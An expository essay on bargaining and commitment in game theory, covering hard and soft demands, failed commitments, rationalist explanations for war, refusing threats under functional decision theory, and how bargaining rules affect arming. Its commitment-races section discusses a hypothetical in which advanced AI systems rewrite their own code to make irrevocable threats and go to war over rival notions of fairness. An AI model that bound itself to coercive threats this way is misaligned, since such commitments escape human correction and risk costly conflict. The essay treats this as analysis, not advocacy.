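Suppose Ann and Ben each commit at the same time to being hard or soft. A hard player demands 7 of the 12 and attacks if refused. A soft player accepts 5 if the other is hard and splits the total evenly if the other is soft. If both are hard, their demands add up to 14, so both attack.

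| | Ben is soft | Ben is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is soft** | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| **Ann is hard** | 7, 5 | 2, 0 |

Each player wants to be hard if the other is soft, and soft if the other is hard. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, with payoffs (7, 5) and (5, 7). Both are efficient, but Ann and Ben cannot tell from the game which one to play.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player is indifferent between the two commitments because they are uncertain about the other's choice. Let Ann be hard with probability a and Ben with probability b.

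- Ben expects 7(1 − a) from being hard and 6(1 − a) + 5a from being soft. These are equal when a = 1/6.
- Ann expects 7(1 − b) + 2b from being hard and 6(1 − b) + 5b from being soft. These are equal when b = 1/4.

Ann and Ben clash with probability 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24. Ann's expected payoff is 5.75 and Ben's is about 5.83, so both do worse than the 6 they each had without binding commitments, even though each commitment was a best reply to what the other was likely to do.

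In the mixed equilibrium, Ben does better than Ann although a fight would hurt him more. A clash leaves Ann only 3 worse off than giving in, but it leaves Ben 5 worse off, so Ann needs to face a higher risk of meeting a hard opponent before she hesitates. This odd result is a reason not to treat the mixed equilibrium as a precise forecast. The players could avoid the waste by tossing a coin that both can see and letting the winner be hard, which would give each an average of 6.

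The risk of a clash depends heavily on how much the players demand. Suppose a hard player demands everything above the other's security level, so Ann demands 11 and Ben demands 9. Giving in is now worth only 1 more than fighting. In the mixed equilibrium, Ann is hard with probability 3/4 and Ben with probability 5/6, so they clash with probability 5/8. Their expected payoffs fall to 3.5 and 2.25.

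A similar model may help explain why people fail to agree even when they know what there is to divide. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining (Crawford, 2013), reviews experiments in which Alvin Roth and his colleagues had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a 1% chance of a personal prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. An equal split of the tickets would be fair in one sense, while giving 80 to the player with the $5 prize would give both the same expected winnings. Between 8% and 33% of bargains failed, and failure was especially common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness.

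Roth suggested that each player was in effect choosing whether to insist on the standard that favoured them. If the players split the difference when both yield, the calculation used for Ann and Ben predicts disagreement about 10% of the time with prizes of $5 and $20. Crawford notes, however, that a more comprehensive experiment later raised problems for Roth's model.

### Commitments that may fail

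Real commitments don't always hold. A union leader who vows never to accept less than 5% may find a way to back down. Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that this possibility can make some risk of conflict unavoidable, even though it might seem to make clashes less likely.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduced the result in a slightly simpler model. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie of size 1. If the demands are compatible, the players get what they asked for and share anything left over. Otherwise, each privately learns their penalty for backing down, which is larger than the whole pie with probability q and zero with probability 1 − q. Each then sticks to their demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing.

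For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability q². If q is below 1/2, every equilibrium involves some risk of conflict.

To see why, let q be 0.2 and suppose that both players plan to demand half. If one demands just under two-thirds instead, the other would rather accept than stick, provided backing down is free. Four times out of five, the first player can also back down for free, so asking for more loses nothing. On average, the larger demand yields about 0.56, which is more than half, so the equal split isn't an equilibrium. As q rises, both players are more likely to be stuck, and the gain from demanding more disappears when q reaches 1/2.

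Weak commitments can tempt Ann and Ben in the same way. Suppose that an attempt to be hard succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the player soft. If Ben also tries to be hard, Ann's successful attempt gains her 1 when his fails and costs her 3 when his succeeds, so trying is worthwhile for her if q is below 1/4. Ben gains 1 or loses 5 in the same cases, so trying is worthwhile for him if q is below 1/6. Below 1/6, each therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither try, which makes their game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The damage is small when q is 0.1, because they clash only once in a hundred times and their expected payoffs are 5.96 and 5.94.

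The damage can be much larger in a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, where players can demand as much as they like and chance alone decides whether an attempted commitment succeeds. If there is any chance of failure, both players try to commit to taking the entire gain from agreement. A player gains nothing by giving in to such a demand, and so loses nothing by making an equally extreme one. If each commitment succeeds with probability q, bargaining fails with probability q², or 81% of the time when q is 0.9. Starting from the threat point of (2, 0), Ann would demand all 12 and Ben would demand 10. If they split the gain equally when both commitments fail, Ann would expect 2.95 and Ben 0.95.

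If commitments are perfectly reliable but committing has a small cost c, measured as a share of the pie, one player can take the whole pie without conflict. The other, sure that the first will demand everything, has no reason to bear that cost for a commitment that can only cause a fight. If neither knows who will take the pie, there is again a mixed equilibrium. Committing gets a player the whole pie instead of half when the other doesn't commit, so each commits with probability 1 − 2c. With a cost of 1%, both commit and clash about 96% of the time.

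*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* attributes the 2008 result to two conditions, that players can attempt commitments only before the negotiations and that these attempts may fail. Dutta pointed out that the result also assumes the chance of success doesn't depend on the size of the demand. In Dutta's main model, the loss from backing down can take any value in a range, and both players learn both losses almost exactly before deciding whether to stick to their demands. A larger demand leaves the other player less to gain by conceding, which makes them more likely to stick and the larger demand less likely to succeed.

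Two players always reach agreement if they face the same uncertain cost of backing down, or if their costs are independent and tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution. Dutta's example of such public costs is the confrontation between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare would lose more by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down.

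Incompatible commitments can also delay agreement rather than prevent it. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments decay at random. The players start with incompatible commitments and agree once one player's commitment has decayed. Faster decay leads to a more equal division.

With more players, the voting rule matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers players who can commit to rejecting any proposal that gives them too little. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if agreement requires unanimity, but every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule, presumably because the others can reach agreement without a stubborn player's vote.

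### What the other side doesn't know

Players who know each other's commitments may still end up fighting if they don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose that only Ann can bind herself, and that if she attacked, Ben would lose 5 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Only Ben knows which amount he would lose. If Ann demands just under 2, he always pays and she gets almost 8. If she demands just under 5, he pays only if he would lose 5 from an attack. She then gets almost 11 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, for an average of about 8.6. She therefore makes the larger demand and has a 40% chance of having to attack. Ben can't prevent this by telling her that he would lose only 2, because he would have reason to say so even if he would lose 5.

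Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a limit on how well any procedure can work when it relies on people to reveal what they know. If a seller and a buyer each know only their own valuation of an object, and either might value it more, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever trade is worthwhile, unless it gets an outside subsidy, forces someone to take part, or gives someone a reason to lie.

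Suppose the object is worth 4 to the seller and 9 to the buyer. To stop the buyer from understating their value, a procedure could charge them the lowest valuation at which they would still have got the object, which is 4. By the same logic, it should pay the seller 9 to prevent overstatement. Someone else then has to provide the missing 5. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives the general reason: the gains from trade aren't large enough to reward both sides for honesty.

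However, the theorem doesn't explain Ann's attack. Ann and Ben both know that peace is better than an attack, and a demand just under 2 would always secure peace. She passes up that guaranteed agreement because she expects more from the gamble.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines a similar puzzle about why states fight when they could agree to the expected result and save the cost of war. Suppose two states can divide $100 peacefully or each pay $20 for an even chance of winning it all. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any peaceful share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B, as long as they don't like risk for its own sake.

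If both sides were certain that they would win, each would value war at $80 and no split would satisfy both. But rational leaders should realise that they can't both be right and that comparing information would help. Fearon's explanation is therefore that leaders have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. A state that would rather concede than fight still gains by appearing willing to fight.

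In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it would fight. In 1904, Russia was almost sure that it could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army, but announcing that its forces were good would not have convinced the Russians.

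A state can make its resolve more believable by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Fearon pointed out that such signals work partly because they create a real risk of war.

Conflict can also occur when everyone's preferences are known but their actions are hard to see. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant who takes part of a prize and a responder who either accepts this or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing. The responder sees the claim only imperfectly, as when a country can't tell whether a rival's construction on a disputed island is civilian or military. The claimant can take more than the whole prize, leaving the responder worse off than after a conflict.

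If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take too much. The responder must therefore fight when the claim looks large enough, but because the responder sees only a noisy signal of the claim, some tolerable claims will look that large too. In the best equilibrium, the claimant takes exactly the whole prize and the responder fights if the signal is above a cutoff. The claimant would give up a small part of the prize to avoid conflict, but the responder couldn't see the concession clearly enough to reward it.

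If the errors are normally distributed, Wolitzky's formula for the cutoff implies that conflict occurs about 4.5% of the time when their standard deviation is 10% of the prize, and about 30% of the time when it is 50%. The game also always has an equilibrium in which the claimant takes too much and the responder always fights.

When the game is repeated and both sides see the same signal, patient players can deter excessive claims by treating a visible line as a tripwire. If only the responder sees the signal, no strategy in a large class can stop the claimant from taking the whole prize. If a conflict can't be reversed once it starts, the probability that one has begun approaches one over time.

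### Binding too little and binding too early

Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem. Two states can see a settlement that both prefer to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it and cannot bind itself in advance to keep it.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed how a rapid shift in power can cause war. Suppose two states share the income from a territory. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income and give the winner the rest. The rising state would win with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 tomorrow.

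The declining state can secure an expected 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the income by fighting now. If it waits, the rising state could secure 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting and so will accept no less, leaving at most 0.44 for the declining state. Both would do better with a permanent equal split than with war today, but the rising state would abandon the split once it was strong enough. The declining state therefore attacks if it cares enough about the future. Powell's general condition is that war becomes unavoidable when one side's power grows, from one period to the next, by more than the total that peace would save.

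Powell applied the same reasoning to prizes that the sides can't divide. They could avoid the losses of fighting by holding a lottery with the same odds as the war, but they don't because the loser might refuse to hand over the prize. Powell therefore considered indivisibility another commitment problem, while Fearon had treated it as a separate, though less important, explanation for war.

Powell also thought that private information explained too little about long wars, because each side usually knows the other's strength well after a few years of fighting. In the months before September 1939, Britain moved towards war as it became more confident that it understood Hitler's aims and could not satisfy them. In standard models of private information, by contrast, a state that knows what its opponent would accept prefers to concede it.

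Ann and Ben fight for the opposite reason. Without binding commitments they would be at (6, 6), but each made a binding commitment before learning what the other had done. An enforcer could prevent a war by holding the rising state to an equal split, but would cause a fight by holding Ann and Ben to their incompatible demands. So whether a greater ability to commit would make conflict less likely depends on what the players can commit to and when.

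### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, players have a reason to commit quickly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could lead to disaster, especially among advanced AI systems that can rewrite their own code. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent makes threats when it expects its target to give in, and it gives in to credible threats that others have already made, unless its reputation matters enough. The first to commit can therefore largely control the behaviour of anyone who commits later.

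In this argument, an agent commits "first" if it commits before learning of the others' commitments, regardless of clock time. Every agent does better by committing first, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought the matter through. Two agents that do this without knowing of each other's commitments may then be bound to fight.

In response to the objection that sensible agents would foresee this and wait, Kokotajlo argued that they would weigh the value of further thought against the advantage of committing early, and would still commit sooner than is good for them as a group. They might therefore be less wise when they commit than they would later become.

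We can test both sides of this argument with the hard and soft demands. Suppose Ann can commit to the hard demand now, and Ben will see this and make the soft demand unless he has already committed to the hard one without her knowing. Let r be the probability that he has.

- If Ann trusts Ben not to commit later, waiting gives her 6 if he hasn't yet committed and 5 if he has. She should commit only if r is below 1/4.
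- If she expects him to commit at the next opportunity, waiting gives her 5 either way. She should commit if r is below 2/5.

Fear of being second makes Ann accept a greater risk of a fight, as Kokotajlo argued. But the reply is partly right too, because if the chance that Ben has already committed is above 2/5, she should wait even if she is certain that he will take advantage of her waiting. Good sense limits the race much less when the demands are extreme. If Ann can demand 11 and Ben can demand 9, waiting gives her only 3, and she should commit unless the chance that he has already committed is above 8/9.

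Agents who are each sensible individually can also clash. When commitments succeed less than a sixth of the time, Ann and Ben both try to commit to being hard, even if they understand the game perfectly. They would still clash less than 3% of the time, so the worst outcomes require commitments that are both reliable and greedy.

People seldom make commitments of this kind, and another objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo replied that AI systems could bind themselves more firmly by changing their code, could prove more easily that they had done so, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These are plausible reasons for concern, but they aren't evidence of how such systems would behave, and he wasn't certain that the problem was a big one. Dutta's results suggest checking whether greedier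 demands are less likely to hold, because the race to commit loses much of its appeal if they are. This wouldn't restrain a system that can make any commitment irrevocable.

Players would avoid some clashes by waiting to read each other's commitments. For example, Ann could commit to being hard unless Ben is already committed to being hard. But Ben could then secure 7 by committing unconditionally first, so the players would still have an incentive to race. A policy of refusing threats might remove that incentive, but only if the players agree on what counts as a threat.

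In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives players gains in proportion to the most that each could have gained. When they meet, each takes the other for a bully, and they go to war.

Ann and Ben can pay each other, so these two rules give them the same division if they start from the same disagreement point. But they may start from different points. Ann might start from the fight at (2, 0), which makes her fair share 7. Ben might start from peace at (6, 6), which makes his fair share 6. Those shares add up to 13, which is 1 more than the 12 available. If both have committed to attack anyone who offers them less than their fair share, they will fight and lose a total of 10.

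## Refusing to give in to threats

Ann threatens Ben only because she thinks he might pay. Suppose she can bind herself to attack unless he pays her 3. She gets 9 if he pays, 5 if he refuses, and 6 if she never makes the threat. So the threat is worth making only if she thinks the chance that he will pay is more than one in four. If she is sure that he won't, she leaves him alone and he keeps his 6.

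When nothing was binding, Ben refused because he didn't believe Ann's threat. Once she has bound herself to it, he believes it, and he gets 3 by paying but only 1 by refusing. The argument for refusing concerns his policy for responding to any such threat, because Ann may know that policy before she decides whether to threaten him.

### Choosing a policy

If Ben can bind himself before Ann does, he can commit never to pay. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) points out that this requires no unusual theory of rationality. The case is harder if Ann has already threatened Ben and he has made no commitment.

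*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory on which he should refuse even then. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent compares the effects each act would have from now on and treats other people's earlier predictions as fixed. Under functional decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if its whole way of deciding led to one act rather than another, including any difference this would make to those predictions.

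One example has two transparent boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected the person to take only that box on seeing it full. Causal decision theory recommends that someone who sees the million take both boxes, because doing so gets them $1,000 more. But people who would take both usually find the second box empty and average about $11,000, while those who would leave the $1,000 behind average about $990,000.

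Ben's situation is similar if Ann predicts what he will do. Suppose she makes her threat only when she predicts he will pay, and her predictions are right with probability r.

- If Ben's policy is to refuse, he expects 6r + (1 − r) = 1 + 5r.
- If his policy is to pay, he expects 3r + 6(1 − r) = 6 − 3r.

Refusing is the better policy for Ben if Ann's accuracy, r, is above 5/8. At 99% accuracy, he expects 5.95 by refusing and 3.03 by paying. If Ann is only guessing, he expects 3.5 by refusing and 4.5 by paying, so he should pay. The argument for refusing therefore depends on Ann predicting Ben's policy fairly well and acting on her prediction. A smaller demand requires better prediction, because Ben loses less by paying. For a demand of 1, r has to be above 5/6.

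In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal rejects its conclusion. Suppose a scandal would ruin you, and you can prevent it by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but has made a mistake this time, and you will never face blackmail again. The philosopher argues that it would be insane not to pay. People who refuse seldom face blackmail, but on this view that is irrelevant, because you are already facing it and can't choose not to be.

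The policy calculation supports paying in more cases than this example suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer's predictions are wrong less than about once in a million times. If the blackmailer is less accurate than that, both ways of reasoning support paying the dollar. If the blackmailer is more accurate but makes the threat anyway, they still give different answers. The referee conceded that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

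The same review suggests a way to get the benefits of refusal without the new theory. Proud or vengeful people would rather suffer than give in, and blackmailers who know this leave them alone. If Ben dislikes giving in by more than the 2 units it would save him, his payoffs change so that refusing is his best choice even after the threat, without any change in how he chooses.

### Accepting just seldom enough

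When people honestly disagree about what is fair, refusing every demand they consider unfair can prevent agreements that would benefit everyone involved. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested a compromise in which you accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you consider fair for them.

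In his example, two players who can read each other's programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). Suppose the second player insists on defecting once while the first always cooperates, which would give (9, 14). The first player would get 1 more by accepting than from mutual defection. But if others can predict that the first player will accept, they have no reason to offer anything better.

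Now suppose that the second player sincerely thinks (11, 13) is fair, while the first thinks (12, 12) is. They could settle on (10, 11). The second player then gets 11, less than the 12 they would get by accepting the first player's idea of fairness, and the first gets 10, less than the 11 they would get by accepting the second's. Neither gains by exaggerating, and both do better than at the equilibrium of (8, 8), though they fall short of the frontier.

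Stuart Armstrong replied with a variant in which each player gets what the other considers their fair share. This gives (11, 12), which is better for both. But a player's idea of fairness then affects only the other player's payoff, so even a slightly spiteful player could greatly reduce the other's payoff without lowering their own. In Yudkowsky's version, a player loses a little with each departure from the other side's idea of fairness.

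In the 2013 proposal, each side prepares a list of concessions to find such an in-between outcome. The list starts with the outcome that side considers fair, and each later outcome is worse for both, as in (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The two sides work down their lists until they meet. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) creates in-between outcomes by randomising instead. Suppose a proposer offers a share of $10 to a responder, who can accept or reject it and considers $5 fair. Accepting every lower offer would invite low offers, but rejecting them all would destroy the whole $10 whenever the proposer honestly thought $4.99 was fair.

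The responder can instead accept low offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts, and so expects less than $5 when the probability of acceptance is below 5/6. To make the proposer's expected payoff fall slightly as the offer gets lower, Yudkowsky suggested accepting an offer of q dollars with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. The table compares these probabilities with acceptance rates he cites from an experiment.

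| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer expects | Accepted by people | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish very low offers much more than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggested that this may make sense if some responders are pushovers. For example, if you accept $3 offers 70% of the time and pushovers accept them 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell you from a pushover gains by offering $3 if more than one responder in 14 is a pushover. A group that scored high on a test of reflective thinking was too lenient with $4 offers. It accepted 92% of them, so a proposer could expect $5.52 from offering $4 and only $4.95 from offering $5.

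### The rule for Ann and Ben

The same calculation works for threats. Let D be what the player making a demand would get if it succeeded, T what they would get if it failed, and F what the other player considers their fair share. Accepting with probability p gives them pD + (1 − p)T on average. This is less than F if

p < (F − T)/(D − T).

In the ultimatum game, with an offer of $4, the probability of accepting, p, must be below (5 − 0)/(6 − 0) = 5/6. Suppose that Ann demands the division (7, 5), that both will attack if Ben refuses, and that Ben considers (6, 6) fair. Then p must be below (6 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 4/5. If Ben accepts just under four-fifths of the time, Ann expects just under 6 and Ben expects about 4, so Ann does slightly better by offering (6, 6).

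If Ann makes the demand anyway, their joint total averages about 10, well above the 2 they would get if a fight were certain but 2 below the frontier. Ben also gets about 1 less than he would by always accepting the demand, a loss he risks in order to give Ann no reason to make it.

Ben's counter-threat helps him here. If Ann alone attacked after a refusal, she would get 5, and Ben could accept no more than half the time. His expected payoff would then be only 3. Attacking as well lowers her payoff when he refuses, so he can refuse less often.

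For Ann's original demand, where she alone attacks, the formula becomes p < c/(t + c), where t is the payment she wants and c is the cost of the attack to her. With t = 3 and c = 1, Ben can pay up to a quarter of the time without making the threat profitable. If the attack would cost Ann 100, he could pay 97% of the time. If it would cost her nothing, even a small chance of payment would make the threat profitable, so he would have to refuse every time. If Ben doesn't know the cost to her, he has to use the lowest one he considers plausible, or risk rewarding her.

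Ann must also believe that Ben will really refuse some of the time. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes telling his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top performance rating, but that the chance would be 90% if he got an average one and 50% if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. He rolled the die in private, though he had offered to use a random number that his boss could check afterwards. Without such a check, a proposer may suspect that the responder will always accept in the end.

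The lottery is useful when people honestly disagree about what is fair, because it preserves most of the gains despite the disagreement. If everyone agrees that half is fair, then, as one reader objected, a fixed threshold ("I'll reject anything below half") would give a proposer the same incentive to be fair, while a lottery might encourage optimists to try their luck.

### When ideas of fairness differ

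At the end of the last section, Ann considered (7, 5) fair, Ben considered (6, 6) fair, and each had committed to attack anyone who offered less. They fought and lost 10. If they use the probabilistic rule instead, the result depends on who makes the offer:

- If Ann proposes (7, 5), Ben accepts just under 4/5 of the time. The average payoffs are about (6, 4).
- If Ben proposes (6, 6), Ann thinks he deserves only 5, so she accepts just under 5/6 of the time. The average payoffs are about (5.33, 5).

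In both cases the proposer gets about what the other player considers fair, and the two players together lose roughly 2 to the disagreement rather than 10. Armstrong's variant would give (6, 5), a loss of only 1. The loss grows with the disagreement. If Ann sincerely thought she deserved 11, Ben would accept her offer less than 4/9 of the time, and they would lose about 5.6 of the 12.

The rule is meant to cause some loss, because without that loss Ann would gain by inflating her idea of a fair share. Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both always reach the frontier and give players no reason to misstate their utilities. He tried to stay as close to the frontier as he could while keeping the incentives right. He acknowledged that nobody had derived the rule, or its notion of fairness, from a formal decision theory.

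The rule also does not stop a player from starting with a greedy idea of fairness. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game announces they will accept any offer with a probability equal to the square of the share they receive. A proposer who takes this announcement as given does best by offering two-thirds. But the responder accepts that offer only 44% of the time, so they expect about $2.96 and the proposer about $1.48. Both would do much better with an even split.

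### What counts as a threat

A responder who rejects $4 loses $4 and costs the proposer $6, so announcing the rejection in advance is a threat by the definition used so far. Ben's policy of refusing to pay Ann is similar, because once she has committed to her threat, his refusal makes both of them worse off. So if both follow the rule "never give in to threats", it seems Ann should ignore Ben's policy just as he should ignore her threat.

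Yudkowsky's fiction includes a society, dath ilan, whose people reject unfair offers and never give in to threats. Readers have tried to find a definition of "threat" that would make the two policies consistent.

One option is to call an action a threat only if it makes sense solely as a way to change the other side's behaviour. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying wants to let the flat to someone who will, so a warning of eviction isn't a threat in this sense. Nor is it a threat when a customer who has found a cheaper supplier warns the old one that they will leave unless the price falls. Someone who receives such a warning is better off for hearing it. Ben, by contrast, would be better off if he couldn't hear Ann, because then she would have no reason to commit to attacking him. This distinction works well for warnings, but rejecting $4 still counts as a threat, since it makes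 sense only as a way of getting better offers.

Another approach compares the other person's outcome with what they would have had if the two had never met. Ann's attack leaves Ben with less than the 6 he would have had without her. A responder who rejects an offer only withholds cooperation, as the house buyer did in Schelling's example. This comparison separates an attack from a refusal to trade, but it treats a responder who insists on $9 the same as one who insists on $5.

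Another proposal is to judge a policy by whether the other player's best reply to it would be good for both sides together. The best reply to "I reject anything below $5" is to offer $5, which wastes nothing. But the best reply to "I reject anything below $9" also wastes nothing, and Ben's best reply to Ann's demand for 3 gives (9, 3), which is also on the frontier. The test therefore needs a standard for how the total is divided as well as for its size.

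The remaining option is to define threats in terms of fairness, so that a player makes a threat by using harm to get more than their fair share. This gives the verdicts Yudkowsky wants, because rejecting $4 then counts as enforcing a fair split and rejecting $8 counts as extortion. But the definition doesn't specify what is fair. If Ann thinks her stronger weapon entitles her to 7, she will regard Ben's refusal as the threat. The rule about threats can therefore settle disputes only between people who already agree, or nearly agree, about fairness.

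Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* treats refusing blackmail, or rejecting a $4 offer with 17% probability, as a way to build a reputation for following one consistent and rational method. Economists usually explain such costly refusals as attempts to build a useful reputation for irrationality. Against this, Yudkowsky argues that someone who is merely throwing a useful tantrum might as well demand $9 as $5. He also cites evidence that people accept $2 much more often when they know that the experimenter didn't allow a higher offer. This suggests that they respond to what the proposer could have chosen as well as to the unequal result.

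Legal deterrence is a hard case for every definition. Prison costs the state money, and its main purpose may be to deter other people from crime. If so, a person who ignored all threats would ignore the criminal law. That would be foolish, because the state has good reason to carry out a punishment that many others will see. In the formula, c is below zero once the state's reputation is included, so punishment benefits the state however often people defy it. The government of dath ilan avoids the problem by using only penalties it would have reason to impose anyway, such as exiling murderers to protect everyone else. A real state that relied only on such penalties would have to give up many useful laws, unless its citizens obeyed those laws because they thought them fair.

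### A rock with $9 painted on it

All of this assumes that the threatener can respond to the target's policy. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* considers an opponent that can't. (LDT is logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes functional decision theory.) In its example, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. One of the players is a rock with $9 painted on it.

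The best reply to the rock is to name $1. But no agent can do as well as possible in every game of this kind:

- Suppose an agent always names $1 against the rock. When it plays against a copy of itself, it can average at most $5, because the game is symmetrical. The rock would get $9 from the same opponent.
- Suppose the agent sometimes names more than $1 against the rock. It then averages less than $1, while an agent that always named $1 would get the full dollar.

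The proof is correct, and it applies to the probabilistic rule too. An agent who considers $5 fair would give in to the rock with a probability just under 5/9 and average about 56 cents, which is 44 cents less than it would get by always giving in. In return, nobody can gain by becoming a rock or putting one in the agent's way, because demanding $9 would bring in less than $5 on average.

It therefore matters how the rock got there. Yudkowsky had already noted that it makes no sense for a farmer to reject a field's "offer" because it yields an unfair amount of grain. Nobody designed the field to exploit the farmer. But if somebody has built a robot that rejects anything below $9, Yudkowsky would offer it $9 no more than 55% of the time.

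Refusing to give in to threats gives threateners a reason to disguise their demands as facts of nature. For example, a company might send a representative who has no authority to negotiate. The target can treat the company as the real opponent and ignore the representative's lack of authority, but only if it is clear who sent the representative. A target who can't tell disguised demands from real facts of nature has to choose between losing money to both and sometimes resisting when there is nobody to deter.

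Defenders of logical decision theory also replied that it is only meant to do best in "fair" problems, where payoffs depend on what a player chooses and not on how they reach the choice. An agent that yields to a natural rock but punishes a player who imitates one creates a problem outside this class. The post's author answered that the class then excludes games against agents who follow the theory themselves, which a theory of bargaining should cover.

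### Refusers who meet

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives as its main objection to policies of fair demands and proportionate refusal that people can make themselves as unresponsive to them as rocks are. Such policies prevent conflict if nearly everyone adopts them, or if the other side observes your policy and makes its best reply. But Ben chose his policy without regard to Ann's so that she couldn't exploit him, and Ann can choose her demand without regard to his policy for the same reason. If each then expects the other to adjust, they are back in the game of hard and soft demands, where both may make hard demands.

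*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* predicts that fair demands will be more common than greedy ones, because more kinds of agents will accept them. It argues that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee this, not that capable agents will usually fight. Two agents may accept the same decision theory but bargain differently because they have different beliefs about likely opponents.

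When a threatener can't tell targets apart, whether threats are profitable depends on how many targets give in. Suppose Ann demands 3 from a series of strangers in Ben's position. Her threats are profitable if more than a quarter of them pay. Each refusal makes threats slightly less attractive in general, but the person who refuses bears the full loss of 2. Refusing therefore contributes to a public good, and people may leave it to others until refusers are common enough, or easy enough to recognise, to protect themselves.

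Negotiators may reject a procedure even if it would make both sides safer. Suppose Ann and Ben could use the 2013 procedure of working down lists of concessions, but Ann is confident that Ben will back down without it. If she agrees to it, Ben no longer has to fear an all-out fight, so he may start with a more ambitious demand. She may therefore prefer to opt out. Ben could try to reassure her by promising to demand no more with the procedure than he would have without it. But Ann would find this promise hard to check, because it depends on what he would have done in a negotiation that never took place.

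## Dividing gains so that weapons do not pay

A player who refuses unfair demands needs a way to tell which demands are unfair. The coco value is the best-supported method so far, but it gives Ann 7 of the 12 because her weapon is stronger, and would give her all 12 if she increased the harm her weapon does from 5 to 15.

Bigger weapons have been free until now. Suppose instead that each player can pay 4 to add 10 to the harm their attack does, and that they then divide the total by the coco value. After subtracting what they spent, they get:

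| | Ben doesn't upgrade | Ben upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann doesn't upgrade** | 7, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **Ann upgrades** | 8, 0 | 3, 1 |

Under this rule, each does better by upgrading, whatever the other does. So both upgrade, the advantages cancel out, and they spend 8 of the 12 on weapons that nobody uses, which leaves 4 to divide.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objected to the coco value in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022) because people who adopt it each have a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting the others.

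Economists had already shown that the choice of rule affects how much people arm. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides that contest some land and divide their workers between making guns and making goods. More guns raise a side's expected payoff from a fight but leave it less to consume. The sides then divide the land peacefully by a rule they knew in advance. Under "split the surplus", both gain equally over the threat point. Under "equal sacrifice", each side falls short by the same amount of the best deal it could get the other to accept.

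Identical sides each get half the land under either rule, but they buy fewer guns under equal sacrifice, so both are better off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution comes between the two rules. When the sides are very different, there may be no rule that is best for both.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) added trade that a war would interrupt. Nash's product rule always leads to some arming, but if the gains from trade are large, at least one of the other two rules leads both sides to buy no guns. If the gains are small, the sides arm under all three rules, and equal sacrifice is best for both.

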